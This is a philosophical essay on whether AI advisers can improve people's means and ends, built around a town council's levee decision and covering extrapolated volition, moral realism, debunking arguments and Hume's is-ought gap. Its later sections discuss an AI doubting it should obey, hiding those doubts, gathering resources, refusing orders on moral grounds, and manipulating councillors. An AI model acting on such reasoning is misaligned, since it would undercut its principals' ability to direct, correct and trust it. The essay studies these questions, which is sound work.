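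Worley, who has practised Zen Buddhism since 2017, uses it to explain why he is wary of training wisdom by measurement. A Zen student spends years with a teacher, including thousands of hours of meditation and instruction, and the teacher watches how the student behaves. The aim is to make the student wise, since someone who had only learned to look wise might pass any simple test. People are poor judges of their own wisdom, so a teacher already recognised by other teachers decides when a student is ready. Worley fears that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its outputs, would teach a superintelligent system to satisfy the measure without becoming wise. He also doubts that the Zen method would work for machines, because it probably depends on teacher and student having similar minds.

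But if wisdom could come only from wise people, it would be hard to explain how anyone first became wise. Worley's own account suggests that people try out rules of thumb, keep those that lead to outcomes they like on reflection, and pass them on. A machine could in principle learn from the same experiments, and from the written record of many traditions at once. Worley also allows that a builder who is not wise could "at least" have a wiser person to check ideas against. With the right help, such a builder might produce a wise adviser, although they would still need to recognise wisdom to choose the helper. Worley's argument makes wise AI look difficult to build, and likelier to come from wise builders, but it does not show that a system cannot be wiser than its makers.

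Training on problems with clear answers might also help with those that have none. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) half-jokingly suggests a way to get good investment advice without learning economics. Find the economists who believed that people had settled the Americas before the Clovis culture, when most experts thought this bizarre, and follow their tips. Those economists picked out a true idea from competing claims about prehistory, and the same ability might help them with competing claims about the economy.

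The suggestion is weak as it stands, because an economist who believed ten strange things would sometimes be right about one of them, and a fair test would look at all ten. But developers can give an AI system thousands of questions with known answers, in many fields, and see whether practice in some fields improves its answers in others. If it does, they have some reason to expect good judgment about fifty-year plans too. They would still be guessing how far the ability extends, and the guess becomes less reliable the less a new question resembles those in the tests.

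### Assumptions that no result can check

Good planning depends on some views that no amount of testing seems able to settle. In the earlier example, the flood plain was worth 100 − 500*p* to the town, where *p* is the chance that the existing levee fails, and the ridge was worth 60. Suppose the evidence shows only that *p* is between 2 and 12 per cent. The flood plain is then worth between 40 and 90. An adviser who uses the middle of the range, 7 per cent, values the flood plain at 65 and recommends it. A more cautious adviser, who compares the worst cases, values it at 40 and recommends the ridge.

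The advisers agree about the river and share the council's aims, but they disagree about how to decide when the evidence does not give a precise probability. The outcome cannot settle that disagreement, because if the houses stay dry, the cautious adviser can say that the council was lucky. Checking which rule had worked better in the past would not help either, because the advisers might disagree about what "better" means and about whether past cases are a good guide to this one. The doubt about past cases also applies to the hope that skill on testable questions carries over to untestable ones, since a person has to accept some principle for reasoning from old cases to new ones before a good record can count as evidence.

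Some writers on AI safety worry that people will leave such questions to AI systems too soon. The first systems people trust with them will start with views on evidence, risk and rational choice, perhaps ones nobody chose on purpose, and may use those views to decide which later views to adopt. Good behaviour in ordinary cases would not show that their principals would accept the starting views on reflection. If the systems then made irreversible decisions, poor starting views could do permanent damage even though everyone involved had meant well.

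Early commitments are an obvious danger. Suppose that an AI system negotiating over a prize of 100 commits itself to accepting any offer above 20, because it is worried about deadlock. It has not thought of a policy proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, which is to refuse unfair offers just often enough that the other side would expect to do better by being fair. If 50 each would be fair, the system could accept an offer of 30 slightly less than 50/70, or about 71 per cent, of the time. The other side would keep 70 when the system accepted and nothing when it refused, so it would expect slightly less than the 50 it could have had from a fair offer. If the system discovered this policy after committing itself, it would be too late to use it. A promise to do whatever a wiser version of itself would want might not help, if the system had already defined "wiser" in terms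 of ideas that it later rejected.

Some of these views may not belong with means. Caution could be something the council wants, in which case a loyal adviser should ask how cautious the council is, and the ends-only reading can cover the case. But a view about how to reason from evidence does not seem to be a preference, and a council that had never thought about the matter might have no preference for the adviser to find.

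An adviser could also give weight to both views. In the example, the flood plain beats the ridge by 5 for the adviser who takes the middle of the range, while the ridge beats the flood plain by 20 for the cautious one. Someone who gave weight *w* to the first way of deciding and 1 − *w* to the second would choose the ridge unless *w* was above 0.8, the point at which 5*w* equals 20(1 − *w*). The council could then reach a sensible decision without finding out which adviser was right. But it would still have to choose the weights and assume that 5 units on one view are comparable with 5 on the other.

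This part of the case for the broad reading comes closest to showing that AI cannot add wisdom its principals lack, but it shows only that people cannot verify that the adviser's views are better than their own. The views might still be better. The adviser could also point out a second way to decide when the council had noticed only one, and the councillors could recognise that as an improvement without knowing which way was correct. They could then build on the ridge this year and leave the flood plain empty, since adding houses there later is much easier than removing them. A government that has to answer an ultimatum by Friday cannot wait like this, and its answer may depend on whatever view of risk its adviser happens to hold.

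## The view that AI can improve ends as well

If the ends-only reading is right, the council will stay indifferent to the villages downstream even after an adviser explains how badly a higher levee would flood them. This may be too pessimistic. The councillors might already have values that would lead them to care about the villages if they thought harder. Or the villages might matter whatever the councillors value, and a sufficiently capable mind could discover this and explain it to them.

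### What a better-informed council would want

People sometimes stop wanting fame once they see how famous people live. Loeb (1995) observes that the later desires in such cases seem to be better, apparently because the person is better informed. Several philosophers have built theories of value on this idea. Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Peter Railton held that a person's good is what he would "want himself to want" if he had full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and made no errors in reasoning.

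Railton's theory can be read as a procedure in which we give a person vivid knowledge of every life open to her, correct her mistakes in reasoning, and ask what this improved version would want her actual self to want. We ask this, rather than what the improved version wants for herself, because the two have different needs. The improved version might long to work on mathematics that the actual person could never follow, and that would tell us little about what is good for the actual person. Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

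A person's idealised preferences are what she would want if she were fully informed and had reflected carefully. If her good depends on these preferences, her present ends can be mistaken by a standard that comes from her. An AI system that helped her discover her idealised preferences could improve her ends without bringing in values of its own.

The councillors' values might not have to change much. In the earlier example, raising the levee was worth 70 to the town and did 100 worth of damage to the villages, while building on the ridge was worth 60 and harmed nobody. If the councillors give damage downstream a weight *w* relative to damage at home, raising the levee is worth 70 − 100*w*, which is less than 60 once *w* is above 0.1. So a loyal adviser would recommend the ridge if the councillors came to care more than a tenth as much about the villagers as about their own residents. A week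 spent helping to clear mud out of people's kitchens might make them care that much, even if a figure in a report would not.

A defender of the conservation claim could answer that the councillors had this wisdom all along. In a sense they did, but without the adviser they would have flooded the villages.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole. He wanted an AI system to act on what people would want under better conditions, because he didn't think programmers could write down human values directly. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes a system that first predicts what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we wish we were, and "had grown up farther together". The system then repeats the prediction for humanity as a whole, looks for the desires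 that converge, and bases its actions on the result.

Each condition is meant to correct a different fault. Knowing more removes factual mistakes, and thinking faster lets people follow arguments that would now take them too long. The third condition gives a smoker's wish to quit more weight than the craving. The last lets people influence one another as they develop, so the system does more than add up billions of private reflections.

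In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes the aim as combining the possible reflective equilibria of all humanity. A person reaches reflective equilibrium by adjusting her general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. The system would then replace its code with whatever had the most coherent support among these equilibria. The programmers would not directly impose their values.

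Railton's theory is about what a person's good consists in, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a method a machine could use. The method could be useful even if the theory is false, just as asking a well-informed friend can be useful whether or not the friend's opinion makes anything good.

But the system must still decide what counts as an improvement. One person might try to become wiser by studying probability and another by going to church, and they might end up wanting very different things. The system could follow each person's own idea of wisdom, but that idea may be poor, since people form it by watching others who seem wiser from the outside. If the system relied on its own idea instead, it would be supplying some of the wisdom that the extrapolation was supposed to find. Yudkowsky has reason to dislike this, since he writes that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew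 better than he did and acted on his behalf.

### Whether one person can compare every life

*Against utilitarianism* discusses a 1994 paper by the philosopher David Sobel, who doubts that anyone could be informed in the way these theories require. To compare two lives fully, it seems a person must know what it is like to live each one. But a villager may be content partly because she has never imagined living anywhere else, and someone who remembers a hundred other lives cannot know that contentment as she does.

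The person could perhaps experience the lives one at a time, forgetting each before starting the next. But to compare them, she would have to remember them all at the end, and her verdict might depend on the order she had lived them in. Someone with so much experience might also see an ordinary life as we see life with severe brain damage, and give advice no ordinary person should take.

An AI system might avoid some of these problems by modelling the lives abstractly instead of having anyone live them. It could also model several versions of the person, starting at different ages and developing along different paths, and let them vote and bargain, though somebody would have to choose the voting rules.

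Most advice, though, doesn't require comparing every possible life. The council is considering three plans, and a councillor can learn something relevant by visiting a village without also learning what it is like to be a monk. Sobel's doubt is a serious problem for the theory that a person's good is whatever comes top of a complete ranking, but much less of a problem for the hope that advice can make someone's ends a little better.

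It is harder to explain why the informed person's wishes should have any authority. We prefer to read a river gauge in good light because the water has a certain level whatever we see. But *Against utilitarianism* points out that people who defend idealised preferences usually think the informed response makes something valuable, rather than detecting a value that was already there. So if a councillor learns that a better-informed version of herself would protect the villages, she can reply that she isn't that person and doesn't want to be. Anyone who thinks this reply is a mistake may have to say that the villages matter whatever she would want.

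### Future Tuesdays and moral realism

Moral realism is the view that some truths about value do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. If moral realism is correct, an AI system might discover some of these truths, as it might discover new theorems.

Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays makes this easier to believe. The man knows that Tuesday's pain will be as bad as any other and that he will feel it. He has made no factual mistake for an adviser to correct, and full information might not change his preference. Yet most people would say that he has a reason to care about Tuesday. If they are right, at least one end can be irrational in itself, and others may be irrational in less obvious ways. The council's indifference to anyone outside the town boundary looks a little like the man's indifference to Tuesdays, though the boundary is less arbitrary because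 the council answers to the voters inside it.

But the man's own wishes may explain what is wrong with him. In Parfit's story, he cares about Tuesday's pain in the normal way once Tuesday arrives. On Monday he might pay £5 to move an operation from Wednesday, with anaesthetic, to Tuesday, without it. On Tuesday morning he would pay £500 to move it back. He would then have spent £505 to keep his original appointment. An adviser could point this out without believing in any objective values. Parfit could answer that the wasted money is not the main thing wrong with choosing agony. One could also imagine a man who doesn't mind the pain even on Tuesdays, but it is unclear that he would be in agony at all. The example gives realism some support, but probably less than it first seems to.

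The Superwisdom Thesis is a much stronger version of realism about AI. It holds that a superintelligent system will become wise about ends simply by being intelligent. The argument is that a system has to tell better from worse to improve itself, and that it would use the same ability in logic, aesthetics and ethics. It would therefore recognise objective value, give up any destructive goals, and preserve humanity because humanity is valuable. An essay written with help from an AI model sets out the thesis, and most of its evidence is about efficient shapes, such as hexagons and spheres.

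The geometry is correct, but it gives the thesis little support, because one shape is better than another only relative to a purpose. Any competent mind could confirm that hexagonal cells need about 7 per cent less wall than square cells of the same area, and this matters to a bee that needs to save wax. A sphere is a good shape for keeping heat in but a bad one for letting it out. Self-improvement is also relative to a purpose, since Bostrom's sand-counting system could judge each new version of itself by how well it counted sand. The thesis would need a separate argument that some purposes are better than others, and that any sufficiently intelligent system would be moved by this.

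A more modest realist would say only that a capable system could discover moral truths if its makers had given it an interest in them. This claim is compatible with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

### Evolutionary debunking

Even if there are moral truths, the values people start from may be a poor guide to them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt an example in which you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments treat natural selection like the pill. Selection favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, and there is no obvious reason to expect those values to be correct.

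Some of these arguments are about particular values, and an adviser could use them to improve somebody's ends. The council may neglect the villages because of a group loyalty that once helped small bands survive. A councillor who came to believe this might trust her indifference less. But, as Dale and Saad warn, a system that learned to reject every value with a similar origin might also reject people's special concern for their friends and families.

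Other versions of the argument apply to all our values, and these are a serious problem for the hope that AI will find moral truth. A system that begins with human moral judgments and makes them consistent may only be making the effects of the pill consistent. It could look for a better starting point, but it would need some view about which starting points are better, and it would probably have learned that view from us too.

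Idealised preferences do not entirely avoid the problem. Suppose a woman believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this belief if she knew how evolution had produced it. Full information includes facts about evolution, so a system trying to work out her idealised preferences would have to take the debunking argument into account. The argument is weaker here, however, because if what is good for her depends on her own attitudes, their odd history does not by itself show that they are mistaken.

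Dale and Saad think that AI systems should err on the side of changing their values too little. A wrong response to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while a correct response would not make a dangerous system safe. People could also correct an overly cautious system if it still accepted correction.

They therefore suggest a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all members agree. In one proposed test, three copies of the OpenAI model GPT-4 would reason as a utilitarian, a believer in moral duties and a defender of common sense. The experimenters would give them fabricated evidence that the belief that early death is bad has an unreliable evolutionary origin. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person does not exist. If all three voted to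 kill, the design would have failed.

Such a parliament would also block some real improvements. If a bad argument for changing values persuades each of three members with probability 0.2, independently of the others, it persuades all three 0.8 per cent of the time. But a good argument that persuades each with probability 0.7 persuades all three only about 34 per cent of the time. The members might also not be independent, especially if they had learned from the same text. Dale and Saad also admit that the design suits cases where waiting is safe, which excludes driving on a motorway. It may suit moral questions better, since people can usually take longer over them.

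### Whether reflection leads people to the same place

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider whether most people would come to accept and act on the correct view of what is good, given superintelligent advice and plenty of time. They quote Bostrom's speculation that our greatest philosophers may be like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do the work. They agree that AI will probably be better at ethics than any human, but don't expect this to bring most people to the correct view.

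The problem of uptake also arises for ends. If moral realism is true, the correct moral view may strike most people as strange. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare persuading someone of a view she would reach after millions of years of thought to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest. On some accounts of moral belief, anyone who believes that something is right is at least somewhat motivated to do it. People might then avoid learning the truth, as some avoid being told how much they ought to give to charity. On other accounts, a person can believe that something is right and have no motivation to do it.

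If realism is false, there may be nothing to make people's views converge. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted to maximize happiness, could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. People would also make different choices about how to reflect, such as how much to trust their first intuitions.

Forethought describes reflection as partly a random walk. Two people who start together and walk ten metres must still be near each other, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. In a simple version, each person's view moves along a line in random steps with a standard deviation of 1. After *n* steps, the typical gap between two people's views is the square root of 2*n*, which is about 14 after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. But if something draws each view a tenth of the way back towards a common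 point at every step, the typical gap never exceeds about 3.2. Moral truths that people could recognise might have this effect.

Shared human nature might also lead people to agree on ends. Bostrom notes that the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill were almost identical compared with the range of possible minds. Forethought doubts that this similarity is enough, because to agree on the best possible future, two people would have to pick the same one from an enormous number of possibilities.

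Wealth might make people more willing to act on better ends, since they eventually run out of things to buy for themselves. The evidence so far is not very encouraging. Forethought estimates that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth without drawing it down, but give away about $50 billion, or about 6 per cent of it.

These are mostly doubts about whether humanity would agree on the best possible future. An AI system could improve the council's ends without bringing humanity close to such agreement. Two councils might each become less cruel and still disagree about art, religion and how many people there should be. Forethought itself thinks that a very good future is most likely to come from a minority who reach the right view and trade with everyone else. People with ordinary tastes might take the Milky Way, for example, and leave other galaxies to the utilitarians.

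### Whether a loyal adviser can be a good philosopher

Wei Dai's *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (December 2025) gives a fuller argument for doubting that AI systems will be both aligned and good at philosophy. As long as the nature of values is unsettled, a philosophically competent system would give some credence to moral realism, under which it might have a duty to do what is right even when its principals want something else. It would also give some credence to the view that an agent's real values are the ones it would reach after its own reflection, and an AI system's might differ from anything a human wants. As long as it took either possibility seriously, it could not be certain that it ought to serve its principals.

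A small chance of being wrong can matter a great deal. Suppose that obeying an order is worth 1 if the system owes its principals obedience, and −20 if there is an objective morality that forbids the order. If the system assigns a probability of 90 per cent to the first possibility and 10 per cent to the second, the expected value of obeying is 0.9 − 2, or −1.1.

Wei Dai thinks that people who are uncertain about morality should gather generally useful resources and avoid moral catastrophes until they understand more. A competent AI system seems to have the same reason to do this for itself. Developers who trained it to be loyal might therefore be training it to reason badly. It might firmly disbelieve in objective morality because that belief fits best with obedience. It might accept that the nature of values is uncertain but never apply this to its own values. Or it might keep its doubts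 and hide them. Corrigibility raises a similar problem, because a system that knew more philosophy than its principals would often have to accept corrections it had good reason to think were wrong.

If this is right, the council must choose between an adviser that is good at thinking about ends and one that is completely loyal. The argument assumes that a system's philosophical beliefs affect what it does, which Wei Dai expects to be true for the foreseeable future.

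One answer is to divide the work among several systems. One system could do philosophical research without treating the results as instructions for itself, while others used the results on behalf of people or simply followed orders. The council could read the research and decide what to do with it. Wei Dai's problem might recur in any system that had to judge how the research applied to a particular case, but that system might need much less freedom than an independent agent.

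Another answer is that the system doesn't have to be certain. An adviser that refused to help flood the villages because it thought this might be wrong would not be fully obedient, but it wouldn't be dangerous unless it also tried to take control. Its doubts could even help the council. A corrigible system might also value remaining correctable by its principals as an end in itself. As it became more capable, it would get better at maintaining that relationship, even when it thought the principals were making a mistake. This probably works if the system holds that aim firmly, but Wei Dai could still ask whether a good philosopher would be justified in doing so.

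*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argues, more optimistically, that a capable system that started close enough to alignment would correct its own remaining errors. The system would have to be willing to change its goals, want to change them towards what humans would agree with after reflection, and be good enough at the research to make progress. It could not use its present goals to decide whether to replace them, because judged by those goals, keeping them would always be the better choice.

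A toy model shows why the starting point matters. Suppose each revision turns an error of size *e* into one of size 2*e*². An error of 0.4 shrinks to 0.32, then 0.20, then 0.08. An error of 0.6 grows to 0.72 and then 1.04. Nobody knows whether revisions in a real system behave this way or, if they do, where the boundary between shrinking and growing errors lies.

The essay is less convincing on why the system should care about human wishes. It says that living things get their purposes from evolution, and that the things they make inherit purposes from their makers. But people use contraception without thinking they have failed at their purpose, so a system could understand where its purpose came from and still not care. The essay accepts that the system must care from the beginning about what humans want. If it does, it could keep improving its understanding of their idealised preferences,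 and so help them with their ends. It would not look for values that humans would reject after reflection, even if those values were correct.

Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, thinks that a good future does not depend on answering every philosophical question correctly today. Advanced systems will probably become capable of the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, and he is more worried about whether they will be disposed to do it. Even if there is no objectively correct way to apply an old moral idea to a new case, people may still want a system to apply it as they would. But a system does not need subtle philosophy to see that people don't want it to kill them or lie about its motives, and on many difficult questions it could ask them.

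Carlsmith's hardest case is manipulation, which could affect any attempt to help people with their ends. A very capable adviser may know that councillors will choose to protect the villages if it shows them the flooded kitchens first, and choose the higher levee if it starts with the town's finances. If it asks which order they would prefer, how it asks may determine their answer. The adviser could tell them this and show them the material in both orders. If their conclusion still depended on the order, it would have to admit that it did not know which conclusion was really theirs.

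## What the is-ought gap does and does not show

An adviser can tell the council how many kitchens downstream will flood if it raises the levee, and how deep the water will be. These facts don't seem to prove that the council ought to leave the levee alone. This is the is-ought gap, Hume's point that conclusions about what ought to be do not follow from premises only about what is. The gap appears to offer a short proof of the conservation claim for ends. On this argument, an AI system can supply facts, but no collection of facts amounts to an end, so it cannot add wisdom about ends.

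The premise about facts is defensible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because an adviser can do more than supply facts for a deduction.

### Hume's two arguments

In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume complains that in every system of morality he has met, the author begins by proving that God exists or making remarks about human affairs, then suddenly switches from "is" to "ought". Readers hardly notice the change, but Hume thinks the author should explain to them how the new kind of claim could be deduced from claims that are entirely different from it.

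Just before this, Hume makes a bolder claim about what morality is. He imagines an oak whose seed grows into a sapling that eventually overtops and kills it. The sapling stands in the same relation to the oak as a murderer does to the parent he kills, yet nobody blames the sapling, so the wrongness of the murder can't consist in that relation. Hume thinks people who look for the wrongness among the other facts of a murder will find only motives, passions and thoughts, until they notice their own disapproval. A moral realist can reject all this and still accept the complaint about "ought". Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, treats the complaint as a strictly logical point and suggests that the rationalist Ralph Cudworth may have grasped it before Hume did.

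Hume's other argument, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, is that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and the arithmetic would not interest him if he wanted nothing. Hume writes that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". A passion, like thirst, doesn't represent the world as being one way or another, so it can't be false. He concludes that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. On this view, a council that preferred a new car park to the villagers' lives would be monstrous, but it might have made no mistake in its reasoning.

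Hume's argument about deducing "ought" from "is" and his claim about motivation are independent. A councillor might accept a valid proof that the town ought to spare the villages and feel no inclination to do it. As Hume puts it, "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." If Hume is wrong about motivation, believing that she ought to spare them might be enough to move her, but she still could not have deduced that belief from a flood map. Hume does use the claim about motivation in a further argument, which the "ought" argument does not rely on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* sets it out in three steps: moral distinctions can influence what people do, reason alone cannot, and so moral distinctions do not come from reason alone.

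Hume also makes a concession that gives an adviser considerable scope to change what people want by correcting their beliefs. He allows that people can call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when it leads them to choose means that won't work. Strictly, he says, the fault is in the belief, but the passion usually goes when the belief does. He might long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and would stop longing for it once somebody convinced him that it wasn't.

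The council's indifference to the villages may rest on a mistake. Perhaps the councillors believe that the villages stand on high ground, or that an insurer will pay for everything. An adviser could correct these beliefs without saying what anyone ought to do, and the indifference might disappear. Hume also thinks people have calm desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, which they barely feel and so mistake for reason. A councillor with these desires would already have a motive to protect the villagers, and might need only to learn that the plan would flood them. Hume's arguments leave an adviser without enough to persuade the councillors only when their indifference rests on no mistake and they have no such desires.

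### Tea-drinkers and hedgehogs

The logician Arthur Prior defended the is-ought gap in a book in 1949 and attacked it in a paper in 1960. His best-known counterexample starts from the premise that tea-drinking is common in England. It follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because a true statement stays true when one adds "or" and any other statement.

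Someone might object that this either-or conclusion isn't a moral one. Pigden (2025), reviewing Gillian Russell's *Barriers to Entailment*, shows how Prior's argument deals with this. If the either-or statement isn't moral, we can use it as a non-moral premise and add another, that tea-drinking is *not* common in England. It follows that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is certainly a moral conclusion. So whether or not the either-or statement counts as moral, one of the two arguments goes from non-moral premises to a moral conclusion.

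The trick does not help the council. The adviser may infer, from the fact that the river rises in March, that either the river rises in March or the council ought to protect the villages. To conclude that the council ought to protect the villages, the adviser would then have to show that the river does not rise in March, which contradicts the fact it started with.

Logicians have long thought of logic as conservative, meaning that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that wasn't in the premises. Prior's example shows that this isn't literally true, since its conclusion contains words that the premise lacks. But Pigden replied in 1989 that the argument is just as valid if it ends "or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs". He says that an expression occurs vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument if we can replace it throughout the conclusion with any other expression of the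 same grammatical type and the argument stays valid. He then proves, for standard first-order logic, that a predicate missing from the premises can occur only vacuously in the conclusion.

To prove this, suppose that a valid argument has the predicate *F* in its conclusion but not in its premises, and that replacing *F* with another predicate *G* would make the argument invalid. Then there is some situation in which the premises are true and the *G* version of the conclusion is false. Since the premises never mention *F*, we can reinterpret *F* to mean what *G* means without affecting them. The premises are still true, but the original conclusion is now false. So the original argument is invalid, which contradicts our assumption.

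If "ought" works like an ordinary predicate, then whenever it appears in the conclusion of a valid argument from purely factual premises, any other predicate could replace it there and the argument would still be valid. The same proof applies to "hedgehog", since nobody can deduce anything interesting about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them. Pigden therefore regards the is-ought gap as true but not profound. People still learn about hedgehogs, often from someone who knows more about them, so the gap does not by itself show that people can't learn what they ought to do in the same way.

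Philosophers have questioned Pigden's repair. It doesn't cover "ought" if that is a logical word like "and". Many systems of deontic logic, the logic of obligation, treat it as one, so Pigden has to argue that those systems are not really logic. Maitzen objects that Pigden classifies a sentence as moral or non-moral partly by the argument it occurs in. A neutral observer might suspect Pigden of choosing the classification that saves his thesis.

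### Barriers that people cross every day

In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell avoids Maitzen's objection by classifying sentences according to what would make them true or false. She treats the is-ought gap as one of several barriers to entailment, in which premises of one kind never entail conclusions of another. For example, facts about particular things don't entail a universal claim, and facts about the past don't entail a claim about the future.

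She illustrates the idea with a story adapted from the philosopher David Lewis. Two gods live on different mountains. One is generous, and the other is angry and throws thunderbolts. Each knows every truth that can be put without words like "I" and "here", but neither can deduce "I am the angry god" from those truths. The truths they share hold whichever god states them, while "I am the angry god" is true only when the angry god says it, so the shared truths cannot entail it.

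"Ought" works in much the same way. Russell holds all the facts fixed and varies the standards by changing which possible worlds count as ideal. A sentence is normative if such a change could turn it from true to false. Factual premises stay true whatever the standards are, so they can't entail a conclusion that a change of standards could make false while the premises are true. The barrier therefore holds unless the premises guarantee the conclusion under every standard. This exception covers Prior's either-or conclusion, which the facts about tea make true whatever anyone ought to do.

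The exception also covers arguments that someone has no duty to do something because it is impossible. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". If they are right, an adviser who proved that nobody could finish a flood wall for the villages by spring would also have shown that the council has no duty to finish one by then.

The barrier between past and future matters most for the conservation claim. A century of river records does not entail that the river will flood next year, or even that water will still run downhill. Yet the adviser forecasts floods by assuming that the river will keep behaving much as it has. If a barrier to deduction were enough to show that an adviser can't add wisdom about ends, it would also show that an adviser can't forecast floods. The short proof would then count against wisdom about means too, which no one who holds the ends-only reading can accept.

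Pigden also argues that the is-ought gap is compatible with moral realism. The past doesn't entail claims about the future, but that alone is no reason to deny that those claims can be true or false. The is-ought gap likewise gives no reason to deny this of claims about value.

People can check a flood forecast against the river, but they have no such check for the claim that the villages matter. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, but both face the same logical barrier.

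### An agreement in the archives

Some philosophers think facts can entail an "ought". Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, starts from the fact that Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." If Jones was serious, sober, not acting in a play and so on, he promised to pay. To promise is to place oneself under an obligation, so Jones placed himself under one. Other things being equal, he is therefore under an obligation to pay, and so he ought to pay. Searle claims that the extra premises are all facts, definitions or descriptions of how people use words. He adds that the conclusion doesn't depend on what Jones wants.

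Suppose the council's adviser finds a 1954 agreement in which the council promised the villages never to raise the levee without paying for the damage. By Searle's reasoning, the council ought to pay, other things being equal. The adviser would have reached this conclusion by searching an archive, without assuming that the villagers' welfare matters.

Sikora (1975) accepts that a promise creates at least a prima facie obligation, one that holds unless something outweighs it, but denies that facts alone can settle whether someone has made a promise. Searle himself discusses another objection, that an anthropologist could follow every step of his argument and conclude only that, according to the people she is studying, Jones ought to pay. He replies that this is a second argument, about what people say, and that it leaves the first unchanged.

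Searle also separates questions within the practice of promising from the question of whether to have the practice at all. Within it, he thinks, asking whether one ought to keep a promise is like asking whether triangles have three sides. But a councillor who asks why the town should be bound by the signatures of dead men may be questioning the practice itself, and Searle's derivation doesn't show that she should accept it. Most councillors accept the practice, so the adviser could probably persuade them by citing the agreement, but it couldn't make that argument for a village to which nobody had promised anything.

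### Values that nobody deduces

If the is-ought gap is real, people cannot deduce their values from facts alone. They evidently do have values, so they must get them in other ways, and an adviser may be able to help with some of these.

The AI adviser could propose a new premise, such as that a flooded house matters as much downstream as it does in town. The council can't deduce this from the flood maps, but it can think about it and agree. In the earlier example, raising the levee scores −30 and building on the ridge scores 60 when everyone counts, so the premise gives the council a reason to choose the ridge. Hume objected to authors who slip in an "ought" and present it as a deduction, so his objection doesn't apply to an adviser that openly says it is proposing one.

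An adviser could also show the council that its values conflict. Suppose that last year a town upriver raised its own wall and flooded the council's fields, and the council recorded in its minutes that this was wrong. The council now says its own plan is acceptable. If the two cases are alike in every way that matters, the council can't be right about both. Logic alone can show this, but not which opinion the council should give up. The council could change its plan, withdraw its complaint against the other town, or look for some difference between the cases. A councillor who is still angry about her fields may find it easier to change the plan than to withdraw the complaint.

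People sometimes come to care about something without any argument. Hume's account of motivation even makes this easier to understand, since if wants are not conclusions, we have no reason to think only arguments can change them. Hume notes that circumstances can make the desire for a trivial good stronger than the desire for a great one, much as a one-pound weight in the right position can lift a hundred pounds. An adviser could make circumstances favour the villages, perhaps by introducing the councillors to a family that lives by the river.

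Arranging people's circumstances so that they want something different can easily be manipulation. A loyal adviser might also have no reason to try it, or even to propose a premise that the council doesn't already hold. These are serious objections to changing a principal's ends, but neither follows from the is-ought gap. To avoid both objections, an adviser might take all its value premises from the council and try to infer them from what the council does.

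### What the council's conduct reveals

We can't infer an agent's goals from its conduct alone. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that the same behaviour fits a good reasoner with one goal and a bad reasoner with a different goal, and that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't settle which is right.

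Suppose that the adviser knows only that the council has decided to build houses behind the existing levee. At least three explanations fit.

| What the council wants | How it reasons | What a loyal adviser would recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Dry houses | Badly, because it overrates the levee | Raise the levee |
| Money from selling the plots, whatever happens to the buyers | Well | Leave the levee and sell quickly |
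| Flooded houses | As badly as possible, always choosing the plan it thinks will serve its aims least | Weaken the levee |

The council's behaviour alone can't rule out that it wants its houses to flood, although nobody would believe this. In the earlier example, the council valued its three plans at 90, 80 and 60, and chose the highest. If we reverse its values to −90, −80 and −60 and suppose that it always chooses the lowest, it chooses the same plan. The same reversal works for every decision the council will ever make, so the adviser can't rule it out by watching for longer.

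Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations, doesn't help much. The reversed explanation is little more than a couple of minus signs longer than the original. Another rival is that the council reasons perfectly and wants only to do exactly what it does in each situation. Writing this down takes a description of the council's behaviour and a short note that this is what it wants. Any complete explanation has to produce the same behaviour, so none can be much shorter than this one. The explanation most people would believe may well be longer, because it has to specify both what the councillors want and their particular weaknesses, such as trusting whatever they grew up with. If the shortest description of the behaviour took 1,000 symbols, the rival might take 1,020 and the sensible explanation 1,300.

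An adviser that relied on simplicity might then conclude that the council never makes mistakes. It would have nothing to correct, even about levees.

To avoid this, the adviser needs an assumption that isn't in its observations, for example that people who build houses usually want them to stay dry. This resembles Hume's is-ought gap fairly closely. To call the council's decision a mistake is to say that the council ought to have decided differently given its aims, and a record of what it did doesn't entail that. But here the difficulty affects means as well as ends, because overrating the levee is a mistake about means only if the council wanted dry houses.

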